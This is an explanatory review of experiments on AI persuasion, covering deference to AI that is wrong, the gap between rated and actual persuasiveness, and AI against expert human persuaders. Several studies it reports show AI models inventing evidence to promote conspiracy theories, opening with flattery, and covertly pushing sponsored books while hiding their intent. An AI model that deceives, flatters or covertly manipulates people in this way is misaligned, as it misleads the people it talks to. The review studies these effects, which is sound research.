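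The findings matter most where people learn the truth late or never. Jones and colleagues mention advice on money, diet and careers, where outcomes take time and have many causes, and historical or political questions that may never be settled. If the findings carry over to these cases, an AI could be wrong repeatedly without losing much influence. Staff may not notice a bad system just by using it, so an organisation that wants them to notice would have to record outcomes and report them back. However, the researchers tested people without feedback only in a group of students, who had five short conversations in one session, earned nothing for accuracy and were not allowed to look anything up.

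### Hints and human advisers

Students who could see that the AI had been right four times followed its bare hint 25% of the time, compared with 67% after a conversation. This is hard to explain by pure pre-emption, under which an accepted authority's answer should be enough by itself. Most of the influence depended on what the AI said in the conversation.

Measured in percentage points, a good record helped more in conversation, increasing switching by 46 points compared with 19 for hints. But Jones and colleagues analysed the odds of switching, which rose about eightfold in conversation and fivefold with hints, and found no clear difference. They suggest that people may learn that the adviser's answer is a good clue, without forming any special bond with the adviser by talking.

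In the fourth experiment, the adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant with the same instructions. Across all five questions, people ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human's 65%. These figures include questions on which the adviser agreed with them from the start. When the adviser disagreed with them on the first question, the figures were 83% and 50%.

Jones and colleagues describe this as greater trust in AI, but the AI also argued better. Its messages were about four times as long as the human advisers', and it used mathematics in 59% of conversations, compared with 13% for the humans. Human advisers made false statements in 35% of the conversations in which they were defending the right answer. One claimed that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. Nobody told participants whether their adviser was a human or an AI, but 94% of those who talked to the AI guessed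 correctly.

A good record also helped the AI much more than it helped human advisers. On the last question, people followed the AI 90% of the time if it had always been right before, and 55% of the time if it had been right on half of the earlier questions. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%. If people treated a record purely as evidence, four correct answers should have counted for a human too. Jones and colleagues think that people may expect machines to be more consistent, or that the humans' poor explanations may have cancelled the benefit of having been right.

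Some of the AI's influence may have come from its manner, since across the experiments it persuaded participants more often when it opened by complimenting their reasoning. People who like to think hard were more difficult to persuade, but those who rated themselves as more expert in the subject were not. The experiments did not vary any of these factors at random, so they may not have caused the differences in persuasion.

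### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) examines beliefs that people rarely get to check. In four studies, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, such as the idea that the government uses aircraft trails to control behaviour. Only people who rated the theory's likelihood of being true between 25 and 75 out of 100 could take part. An AI then argued for or against the theory in a text conversation, and participants rated the theory again. A fact-checking AI judged 91% of the theories in the first three studies to be false.

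| AI | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change in belief when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 points | −12.1 points |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 points | −12.9 points |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 points | −11.0 points |

The first two versions were allowed to invent evidence. The standard model tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations, so its safeguards made almost no difference. In the fourth study, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points when instructed to raise it, and lowered it by 17 to 25 points when instructed to lower it. GPT-5.2 usually refused to promote the theories or argued against them, so belief fell by 14 points even when it was instructed to raise it.

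People rated the misleading AI more highly. In the first study, its arguments averaged 4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84 for the AI that argued against the theory, and people found it more informative and less adversarial. Trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after the misleading conversation and by 0.37 after the other. Participants did not yet know that the AI might have lied. They had also picked theories that they found partly plausible, so they may have liked the AI that supported their suspicions.

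Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments made it roughly two-thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories. False claims fell from 22.8% to 5.9% of the claims it made for the theories. In about 15% of conversations it made little attempt to promote the theory, and often argued against it after going through the facts. When it did try, it still had about 64% of the standard model's effect, because it could select true facts and leave out the context. The instruction hardly affected how well it argued against the theories. Costello and colleagues compared people they had recruited for separate studies, so the size of the reduction is less certain than if they had assigned the instruction at random.

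The misleading AI's effect on belief was reversible, at least in the short run. After the first study, the researchers told the people who had talked to it that it might have used false information, and a second AI then rebutted its claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. The participants evidently did not dismiss all AI after learning that one had misled them. However, they received the warning and the rebuttal together, so it is unclear which of the two changed their minds.

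The study also does not show how long the correction lasted. An earlier experiment suggests that such corrections may last. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), GPT-4 Turbo argued with 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory. Their belief fell by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later.

### Does the truth have an advantage?

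When Costello and colleagues let GPT-4o lie, it was about as good at promoting conspiracy theories as at arguing against them. Large changes in belief were more common when it argued against them. In the first study, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. Arguing against a theory also had a larger effect on what people said they would post online. In the fourth study, it cut the share of people willing to post in the theory's favour by about 24 percentage points, while arguing for the theory raised that share by at most 9.

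Jones and colleagues found that an AI's advantage when arguing for the true answer depends on how confident people are in their own. Among people who were 50% confident, the AI was about equally persuasive arguing for the true or the false answer. Among those who were 90% confident, it was about 17 points more persuasive arguing for the true one. Confident people resisted the AI much more when they were right than when they were wrong, perhaps because those who were right knew enough to find the flaw in a false argument.

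The two papers agree more than they seem to. Costello and colleagues accepted only people who were unsure, and Jones and colleagues also found almost no advantage for the truth among unsure people. Neither paper shows how easily an AI could convince a firm sceptic that a conspiracy theory is true.

Part of the advantage of correct answers may come from the AI rather than the listener, because some false answers are hard to defend. One question was when a jar is half full if the sourdough starter in it doubles in size every day and fills the jar on day 10. The correct answer is day 9. When GPT-4.5 had to argue for day 5, it gave up in 54% of conversations.

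Whether an AI loses influence when it is wrong also depends on how influence is measured. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people took a quiz for money while Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. They chose its answer 89% of the time when it was right and 46% when it was wrong. This gap partly reflects what people already knew, since those who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right. Compared with that score, truthful arguments raised accuracy by 12.2 points and false ones lowered it by 15.1, so false arguments seem slightly more influential by this measure.

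That comparison isn't quite fair either, because truthful arguments could correct only the 30% or so of answers that were wrong, while false arguments could spoil the 70% that were right. Assuming nobody moved away from the AI's answer, truthful arguments corrected about 41% of the errors people would have made, and false arguments spoiled about 22% of their correct answers. On this measure, which is closest to the switch rate, truthful arguments again had more influence.

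### What is a fair test of reliability?

The easiest way to vary an AI's reliability is to tell participants how accurate it is, but they may not take the number at face value. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), people trusted a system's predictions more when they saw any accuracy figure, even 50%, which is no better than chance when there are two options. The effect almost disappeared when the researchers explained the figure in terms of frequencies. *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) found that analogies could make stated accuracy easier to understand without necessarily improving how people relied on the system.

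Researchers can let people see the AI succeed and fail. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, found that both stated and observed accuracy affect trust, and that the effect of stated accuracy can depend on the accuracy people observe. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, found that both kinds of accuracy generally affect people's willingness to follow a model more than the model's own confidence does.

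People may respond too weakly to an AI's errors. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 Americans ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. Someone who expected the tool to succeed as often as before should have bid about 45, 35 or 25 cents. The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents, so they fell by only 6 cents between one failure and five, instead of about 20. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so the low bids may partly reflect doubts about their own skill. They did not clearly bid less when the tool had failed on easy diagrams than when it had failed on hard ones.

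Single events also carry a lot of weight in a short record. In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021), people generally trusted a system more as they saw that it was accurate, but their trust dropped right after following it had made their answer worse. Someone who sees such a case just before the final question may look more sceptical than someone who saw it earlier, even though both have seen the same record.

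The remaining option is to let the AI make errors that people can detect for themselves. Liu and colleagues found signs that this can reduce its influence. After Claude had argued for a wrong answer and people had stayed at least 80% sure of the right one, they went along with Claude 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. Human persuaders lost no influence in the same situation. But in the study by Landes and colleagues, a chatbot was no less influential after it had recommended interpretive dance.

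People may also miss an AI's errors even when they have the information to spot them. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) found that people who could see how a simple model worked were worse at catching its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to take in. Experimenters therefore have to check whether participants noticed the errors. If participants didn't, their continued reliance can't show whether they would defer to an AI they knew to be unreliable.

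## Is an AI as persuasive as people think it is?

People can misjudge how much an AI influences them, just as they can misjudge how often it is right. To find out whether they do, researchers have to measure the AI's influence separately from people's beliefs about that influence.

Suppose a city plans to charge drivers for entering the centre, and a chatbot writes an argument in favour. Four numbers could describe how persuasive the text is:

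- A campaign consultant forecasts that it will raise its readers' support for the charge by 10 points out of 100.
- Readers rate it 6 out of 7 for persuasiveness. This is its perceived persuasiveness.
- Readers report that it raised their own support by 2 points. This is felt influence.
- In a randomized experiment, people who read it end up 4 points more supportive than people who read something unrelated. This is the actual effect.

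In this example, the consultant overestimated the effect and the readers noticed only half of it. We can't tell whether the rating of 6 is too high, because a rating doesn't correspond to any number of points. Ratings can only show which messages people find more persuasive, and those may not be the ones with larger effects.

### Why researchers cannot observe one person's effect

The actual effect of a text on one reader is

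Y(1) − Y(0),

where Y(1) is the reader's answer after reading it and Y(0) is the answer the same reader would have given at the same moment without it. A person either reads the text or doesn't, so one of the two answers is always missing. Statisticians know this as the fundamental problem of causal inference, from a paper by Holland (1986), *Statistics and Causal Inference*.

A reader's answer before seeing a text doesn't establish what they would have answered later without it, because they might have changed their mind on second thoughts anyway. When people say how much a text changed their mind, they are guessing what they would otherwise have answered.

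With random assignment, the readers' average minus the non-readers' average estimates the average of Y(1) − Y(0), although nobody knows the difference for any one person.

Researchers can also compare average effects between groups that they define before the experiment, such as older and younger people. They can't estimate the average effect on people who say afterwards that the text influenced them. The control group didn't read the text, so researchers can't tell which of its members would have said the same.

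### Do better-rated messages persuade more?

Researchers like ratings because one person can rate a dozen messages in a few minutes and the study needs no control group. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), people rated the persuasiveness of posts that appealed for donations. Posts by LLMs averaged 5.09 and posts by humans 4.84, a difference of 0.23 SD. To conclude that an AI would raise more money for a charity, we would also need to know that better-rated appeals bring in more donations.

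Most of the evidence on this question comes from older research on health campaigns and advertising. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages* (Dillard, Weber and Vail, 2007) combined 40 results and found a correlation of 0.41 between how effective people rated messages and their attitudes, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Correcting for imprecise questionnaires raised this figure above the correlation in the raw data. The paper concluded that ratings are useful, especially when the actual effect is hard to measure.

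In 2018, the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe reviewed 151 pairs of messages for which researchers had both persuasiveness ratings and actual effects. The better-rated message was more effective in 58% of the pairs, which was not significantly better than chance. If the pairs are independent, a rough 95% interval runs from 50% to 66%, so ratings could be anywhere from useless to moderately useful for choosing between two messages.

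Advertisers seem to do about as well. According to *Predictive validity of evidence-based persuasion principles*, copy testing, in which consumers respond to an advertisement before its launch, picked the more effective of two advertisements 59% of the time. Effectiveness was measured by whether people remembered the advertisement the next day, which is at best a stand-in for persuasion.

Some of O'Keefe's mismatches may be the fault of the experiments rather than the ratings. When two messages differ only slightly, a small experiment will often find the wrong one more effective. Imagine that ratings identify the truly better message 65% of the time, that experiments do so 75% of the time, and that their mistakes are unrelated. They will then agree on

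0.65 × 0.75 + 0.35 × 0.25 = 57.5%

of pairs, which is almost exactly what O'Keefe found. Even so, a 65% success rate would be a weak basis for claiming that one message persuades more than another.

*The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors* describes how ratings led researchers to expect differences in the messages' effects that mostly did not appear. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, people rated many short messages, and several scored significantly higher than a control message. The researchers then tested four messages on separate groups. All four raised people's intentions to follow health guidelines compared with no message, but across three studies none consistently did better than a standard public health message. A reminder seems to have helped, whatever its wording.

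### What a correlation across people can hide

Dillard and colleagues' correlation of 0.41 doesn't show that ratings can be used to identify the better message, although it looks more encouraging than O'Keefe's 58%. In this invented example, three people read and rate message 1, and three others read and rate message 2. The table shows how many points each person's attitude shifts towards the message they read.

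| | Ratings | Shifts | Average rating | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message 1 | 2, 4, 6 | 3, 5, 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Message 2 | 4, 6, 8 | 1, 3, 5 | 6 | 3 |

Among the readers of each message, someone who gives a rating two points higher also shifts two points further, so the correlation between rating and shift is 1. But message 2 has the higher average rating and persuades less, so the ratings rank the two messages in the wrong order. Pooling all six readers still gives a correlation of 0.45, slightly higher than Dillard and colleagues found.

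This can happen because a correlation doesn't change when everyone's score rises or falls by the same amount. If elegant prose adds two points to every reader's rating without changing anyone's shift, the correlation among those readers stays the same. People who already like a cause may both rate its messages highly and be easy to persuade, which produces a correlation among people whichever message they read.

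The distinction matters for AI because studies that compare AI-written and human-written texts are comparing messages. LLMs write fluently, and fluency may well raise ratings, but a correlation across people cannot show whether it also raises the actual effect.

### The case for ratings

Several researchers replied to O'Keefe in print. Davis and Duke (2018), in *Evidence of the real-world effectiveness of public health media campaigns*, argued that the success of such campaigns supports using ratings to plan them. But a successful campaign doesn't show that the messages its planners rejected would have done worse.

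A later randomized trial is stronger evidence. In *Examining the longitudinal relationship between perceived and actual message effectiveness*, Ma, Gottfredson and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 1,514 American adolescents to watch anti-vaping advertisements or control videos over three weeks. Participants rated the advertisements more highly than the control videos, and those who saw the advertisements ended up less susceptible to vaping. Early ratings also predicted susceptibility at every later visit.

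*Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* cites this trial to defend its use of ratings to compare political advertisements. The trial doesn't fully support that use, because it compared anti-vaping advertisements as a group with control videos. People could probably tell which of those would discourage vaping, but they might still be unable to pick the most effective of ten similar anti-vaping advertisements.

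Another worry is that people rate a message highly because it has already persuaded them. *Does perceived message effectiveness cause persuasion or vice versa?* tested this with statistical models of how people responded to frightening health messages. In two data sets of about 200 people each, the results fit better with high ratings leading to persuasion than with the reverse. But people rated the messages and answered the questions measuring persuasion in the same session, so the models can't establish which came first as firmly as an experiment could. Even if the ratings did come first, the finding concerns differences between people.

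Bigsby, Cappella and Seitz (2013), in *Efficiently and Effectively Evaluating Public Service Announcements*, dealt with the problem more directly. They had 1,139 smokers each watch four randomly chosen anti-smoking announcements, and used each announcement's average rating instead of each smoker's own. They reported further support for ratings, and in a summary for general readers they call ratings an efficient way to identify successful messages. Their analysis is the right kind for choosing between messages, and it suggests that O'Keefe's 58% may be too pessimistic for some topics.

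Researchers who doubt ratings can instead measure attitudes before and after the message. People still have to report their attitudes honestly, but they don't have to judge the message's effect. O'Keefe examined this approach too, in *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes*, which draws on 317 studies. *Using survey experiment pretesting to support future pandemic response* summarises his results: the message that did better on attitudes also did better on behaviour in 49 of 60 comparisons, or 82%. For stated intentions, the figure was 102 of 109, or 94%. Both outcomes came from the same studies. If they also came from the same participants, a chance difference between two groups could have pushed both outcomes in the same direction and made the agreement look stronger than it is.

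*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* tests AI-written texts by measuring changes in readers' attitudes, because people can come to think better of a message without changing their minds about the issue.

### Ratings of an AI and its actual effect

What people think of an AI can change how much it persuades them. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), people discussed a belief with ChatGPT, which tried to correct it while following instructions to stay truthful. Some first read a short message implying that ChatGPT was biased towards the party they opposed, which reduced their change in belief by 28%. The researchers think the message worked mainly by changing how people saw the chatbot.

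*Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) found signs that ratings of an AI can change without a similar change in its effect. Each of the 24 participants wore a virtual reality headset and had four conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against an opinion they held. In two of these, the chatbot received the participant's heart rate and pupil size from the headset, along with instructions to adapt its tone. Participants learned about the sensing only halfway through.

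Before participants learned about the sensing, they rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it had the data. Afterwards, the difference was only 0.33 points. Across all the conversations, participants shifted an extra 0.57 points towards the chatbot's position when it had the data (95% interval 0.06 to 1.07), and Wei and colleagues found no clear evidence that this extra shift changed after the disclosure. The ratings alone might therefore mislead someone into thinking that disclosure removed most of the persuasive advantage of sensing.

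But the study had only 24 participants, so it could easily have missed a change in the effect on attitudes. The disclosure always came in the middle, so fatigue or familiarity could have lowered the later ratings. Once participants knew about the sensing, they believed it was happening in both remaining conversations, which may have made the two seem more alike.

### Do people notice when an AI influences them?

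When asked whether something made them more or less supportive of a policy, people often report their attitude instead of the change in it, according to *Asking About Attitude Change* (Graham and Coppock, 2021). The question is therefore a poor measure of felt influence, though it is the obvious one. Someone who already favours the city's driving charge may say that the chatbot's text made them "more supportive", meaning only that they support it. When Graham and Coppock asked a randomly chosen group of participants to state their opinion first, that group exaggerated the change substantially less.

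Graham and Coppock propose asking people for their current attitude and then for the attitude they would have if they had never received the information. The difference between the two answers is the reported change. They later corrected a few errors in their paper, but *Errata On Graham and Coppock (2021)* confirms that the usual question gives the wrong direction for an effect far more often than theirs does.

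Studies that rely on people's own sense of how much they were influenced are hard to interpret. In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) had 770 Italians chat with an LLM once a week for four weeks about climate change, health misinformation or math anxiety. After each chat, participants said how much it had changed their views. Those who reported more change tended to trust LLMs more, to be more agreeable and extraverted, and to enjoy thinking hard.

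Carrillo and colleagues describe agreeable people as more susceptible to persuasion. But agreeable people may just be more willing to tell a researcher that a conversation changed their mind. Everyone in the study talked to an LLM, so there was no control group to show how much the same kinds of people would have changed their views without one. Another experiment would have to test whether the people who report being influenced are the ones whose views change.

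People can notice that an AI is influencing them and still be swayed. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) asked 240 people to rank three drug company stocks, discuss them with an AI that argued for a ranking chosen in advance, and rank them again. For half the participants, the AI tailored its arguments to their values and circumstances. The tailoring increased the share who reconsidered their ranking from 35.0% to 59.2% and moved people's rankings towards the AI's. Those participants noticed the tailoring and reported being influenced by the AI more than the other participants did.

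Participants were right about the direction of the effect, although the study can't show whether they noticed its full size. They may not have wanted to resist, since an argument that fits your circumstances can be a good reason to change your mind. Participants also noticed when the AI matched its style to their personalities, but this didn't reliably change their rankings, so noticing that an AI is adapting to you isn't enough to produce the effect.

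Rahman and colleagues also found no clear change in how correct, intelligent or trustworthy people thought the AI was. With 120 people on each side of the comparison, they could have missed a difference of up to about a quarter of a standard deviation. Still, a company that monitored only users' opinions of its AI could miss a large change in how much the AI influences their decisions.

In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) conclude that people often underestimate an AI's influence. Their 278 participants judged four products sold on Amazon, including a camera and a dog leash. They first saw the description, and then an AI summary of customer reviews and some of the reviews, in random order. The researchers had rewritten some of the summaries to turn favourable comments into unfavourable ones. Participants' opinions shifted in the direction of the AI summary, especially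 when it was negative or came before the reviews. Yet participants consistently ranked the reviews as more helpful, even when the summary had influenced them more.

However, how helpful people find a summary may differ from how much they feel it influenced them. A shopper may know that a summary put them off a camera and still find the detailed reviews more useful. When the summary and the reviews conflicted, participants' judgments also followed the reviews more closely overall, as their rankings would suggest. To show that people underestimate the summary's influence, researchers would have to ask them how much it changed their judgment and compare their answers with the actual effect.

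Some changes are easy for participants to overlook. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) asked 304 people how likely claims were to be true, or how much they agreed with opinions, before and after they read an AI's response. Someone who goes from 80% to 60% still believes the claim, and might sincerely say the AI hadn't changed their mind. Wu and colleagues therefore recorded both changes of side and changes in the strength of people's beliefs. Detailed answers in a moderately confident tone produced the largest changes overall. Highly confident answers also shifted people's beliefs, but made them change sides less often.

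Participants sometimes moved away from the AI's position, often because they had misunderstood which side it was on. If researchers asked these participants how much the AI had persuaded them, their answers would be about an argument the AI never made. Researchers who measure how influenced people feel therefore also need to ask what people think the AI argued.

People can change their behaviour without showing more awareness of manipulation. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), timely warnings reduced how often people followed a manipulative AI's recommendations from 71.7% to 53.7%, but did not clearly increase how often they flagged manipulation or said they had noticed it.

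### Other people's minds, and experts' forecasts

People often think that the media influence others more than themselves, which communication researchers call the third-person effect. They may be less sure that they can resist AI's influence. *We Are Equally Vulnerable?* (Fu and Li, 2026) surveyed 726 people about AI-generated misinformation and found that they saw themselves, as well as others, as easily influenced.

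A survey of this kind doesn't measure how much an AI actually persuades people, but it can reveal a mistake if their estimates for themselves differ, on average, from their estimates for the average person. Suppose everyone in a town estimates how far an AI's message would move them and how far it would move the average resident. If the estimates average 2 points for themselves and 8 for the average resident, they can't both be correct, because the effect on the average resident is the average of the effects on all residents. Only an experiment could show which estimate is further off.

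In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, 1,034 academics, behavioural science practitioners and laypeople predicted how well seven messages would encourage Americans to wear masks, compared with a baseline message. Their forecasts were correlated with the results, and the academics and practitioners did better than the laypeople, but all three groups overestimated the effects. For example, a forecaster who predicted effects of 4, 8 and 12 points when the true effects were 1, 2 and 3 would rank the messages correctly but overestimate each effect fourfold.

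Professional experience doesn't always help people predict which messages will persuade. Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024), in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, asked people who work for campaigns, polling firms and advocacy groups to predict the effects of 172 messages on 21 political issues. These professionals did no better than members of the public, according to Yale University's news release, *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024). In *Predictive validity of evidence-based persuasion principles*, experts correctly picked the better of two advertisements 55% of the time.

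Lack of feedback may be part of the reason. A consultant whose candidate wins still doesn't know which message helped, much like the students in Jones and colleagues' study who never saw the correct answers. Forecasts might improve as campaigns run more of their own experiments.

Both Broockman and colleagues' study and the mask study concerned messages written by people. Forecasts about AI might be less accurate, since forecasters have less experience of it and may rely on alarming headlines, or they might show the same tendency to overestimate. The overestimates in the mask study are a reason to doubt confident predictions about AI persuasion but don't show how large the error would be.

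### An experiment that measures all four

To compare beliefs with reality, researchers need to measure all four quantities for the same messages. They could choose ten policies and collect ten texts in favour of each, five written by an AI and five by people. They would then collect data from four kinds of participant, all drawn at random from the same population except for any experts among the forecasters.

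| Quantity | Who supplies it | What they answer | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Forecasters | How much more will readers of this text support the policy than people who did not read it? | Points |
| Perceived persuasiveness | Raters | How persuasive is this text? | 1 to 7 |
| Felt influence | Readers, after their final answer | How much would you support the policy now if you had not read this text? | Points |
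| Actual effect | Readers and a control group | How much do you support the policy? (asked before and after) | Points |

Each reader answers a question about one policy, reads one randomly chosen text about it and answers again. The control group reads something unrelated between its two answers. The actual effect of a text is the difference between its readers' final answers and the control group's, adjusted for the first answers. The adjustment makes the estimate more precise because first answers predict much of the variation in final ones.

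The people who rate a text's persuasiveness have to be different from the people whose opinions are measured after reading it. Someone who has just called a text highly persuasive may feel that they ought to change their mind, and someone who has changed their mind may justify it with a high rating. Separate samples also help when a text happens to get unusually agreeable readers. Its estimated effect may be too large, but those readers don't affect its rating.

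Only readers can report how much influence they felt, so the researchers ask them only after the final answer, when the question can no longer change it. They should ask the control group the same question. If people who read an article about gardening say it raised their support for a driving charge by a point, the question itself produces a point of felt influence.

Before anyone reads a text, the researchers could ask a random half of both the readers and the control group how much an AI's argument would change their minds. This would avoid the problem with felt influence, because the control group would answer too. The researchers could then check whether people who expect to resist change their minds less. The question might put people on their guard, so the researchers would ask only half and compare the two halves to check.

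The experiment needs many texts because a comparison of one AI text with one human text could reflect a lucky choice. It also needs many readers per text. Let the final answers, after adjustment, vary with an SD of 15 points, and let the true effects of texts on the same policy vary with an SD of 1.5 points. With 200 readers per text, the standard error of each text's average is 15/√200, or about 1.06 points. Random error of this size multiplies the correlation between ratings and effects by

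√(1.5² / (1.5² + 1.06²)) ≈ 0.82.

A true correlation of 0.6 would then appear as about 0.49. With 50 readers per text it would appear as 0.35, and the researchers might wrongly blame the ratings. Recruiting 200 readers for each of 100 texts, plus a control group of 400 for each policy, would take 24,000 people, which is expensive but feasible. *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments in which American political campaigns tested 617 advertisements on over 500,000 people.

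With four quantities and 100 texts, researchers could find some comparison to support almost any headline, so they should choose the main comparison in advance. They might preregister a comparison between the AI's average forecast advantage over human writers and its actual advantage in effect, both in points. To test the ratings, they could plan to correlate each text's average rating with its effect, comparing only texts on the same policy. They should also decide how to select the texts. If they keep the best five of 50 AI drafts but the first five texts that people submit, the selection alone may give the AI an advantage.

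Conversations are harder to test this way because every participant gets different replies. Raters could read transcripts, but a reply that answers one person's objection may not persuade another reader. Researchers could instead randomly assign people to many versions of a chatbot, each with different instructions, and ask some participants to rate their own conversation after the final answer. Those participants would then contribute to both the ratings and the estimated effects, unless the researchers excluded everyone who gave a rating from the estimates.

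## Does persuasion measured in a study carry over to ordinary use?

In most experiments so far, researchers paid people to read an AI's message or discuss a set topic with a chatbot. Outside a study, an AI's influence on a population depends on *exposure*, the share of people who encounter the persuasive message, and *potency*, how much the message persuades those who do. Most experiments guarantee exposure and measure only potency.

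*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence on potency. Its four experiments included 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation, which lasted a median of 14 minutes. Some talked to a person who tried to persuade them, and others to an AI that tried to do the same, such as Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was human.

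| Persuaders | Pay and preparation | Effect compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | £12 an hour, £10 bonus for the best tenth | 4.7 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour, prizes of up to £1,000, a week's notice of the issues | 6.9 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | £24 an hour, the same prizes, a bonus for each conversation | 7.2 points |
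| 56 elite debaters | £30 an hour, the same prizes and bonuses, about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 points |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | As before, plus about 8 hours of coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | Instructions to persuade with information | About 12.9 points |

The debaters included four world champions, and they had voted on which positions everyone would argue. The bonuses averaged £8 to £10 per conversation and depended on how persuasive someone was relative to the AI. Pay, skill and preparation varied together, so the table can't show how much each helped. But the results make it hard to argue that the AI won only because its opponents weren't trying. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's.

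### Where the AI's advantage came from

The debaters might have lost because they didn't know what works in a text chat with a stranger. To test this, Hackenburg and colleagues gave them a coaching tool that let them talk to the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. The tool also showed how far each of their conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have written in their place at any point. Afterwards, the debaters made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their effect rose by only 1.0 point (95% interval −0.5 to 2.5). The AI in the same experiment still beat them by 4.1 points.

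The AI normally answered in under a second with an average of 294 words, whereas the debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers then limited the AI to about the same length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6). Its conversations still lasted longer (6.4 turns compared with 4.7), so it wrote more in total than the debaters but was no more persuasive.

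This result suggests that the AI's advantage came from the quantity of text rather than a special skill with words. The handicap changed speed and length together, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. The handicap also cut the number of checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. However, nobody randomly assigned the number of claims, so groups that made more may have differed in other ways.

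If claims do persuade, it is unclear how. Each claim might add a little conviction, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular person. People might also treat a long list as a cue that the case is strong, without weighing its contents. Participants were poor at telling accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with how strongly participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up.

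The AI wasn't labeled as an AI, so a label can't explain its lead either. Participants could still have guessed that it was an AI, since 294 words in a second is faster than people can type, and the researchers did not ask whether they had.

### A donation and a free book

Reporting a changed attitude on a slider takes little commitment, so in the fourth experiment Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain what a donation achieves. Compared with the control group, people gave 21.3 pence more after talking to the AI and 6.6 pence more after talking to a canvasser.

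In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) objects that decisions about fractions of a pound may be weak evidence about real donations. People who give away 40 pence of a bonus they have just received may be much harder to sign up for £10 a month. The canvassers also could not use their voices or faces.

When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, most of the influence had faded. Five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, participants got another £1, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it they donated.

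Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, studied a choice that people already make with an AI's help. They asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to choose one book to keep from a large Kindle catalogue. The program secretly picked a fifth of the books at random as "sponsored". Because the selection was random, sponsored books were no better than the others on average, and people who ignored the promotion should have chosen one about 20% of the time.

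| How the site promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Near the top of ordinary search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First in a chatbot's list, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

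Participants who noticed bias named the books they thought the chatbot had promoted, and the detection score is the share of those books that were sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. Only 22.3% of people who talked to the persuading chatbot reported any bias, although those who did were usually right about which books it had favoured.

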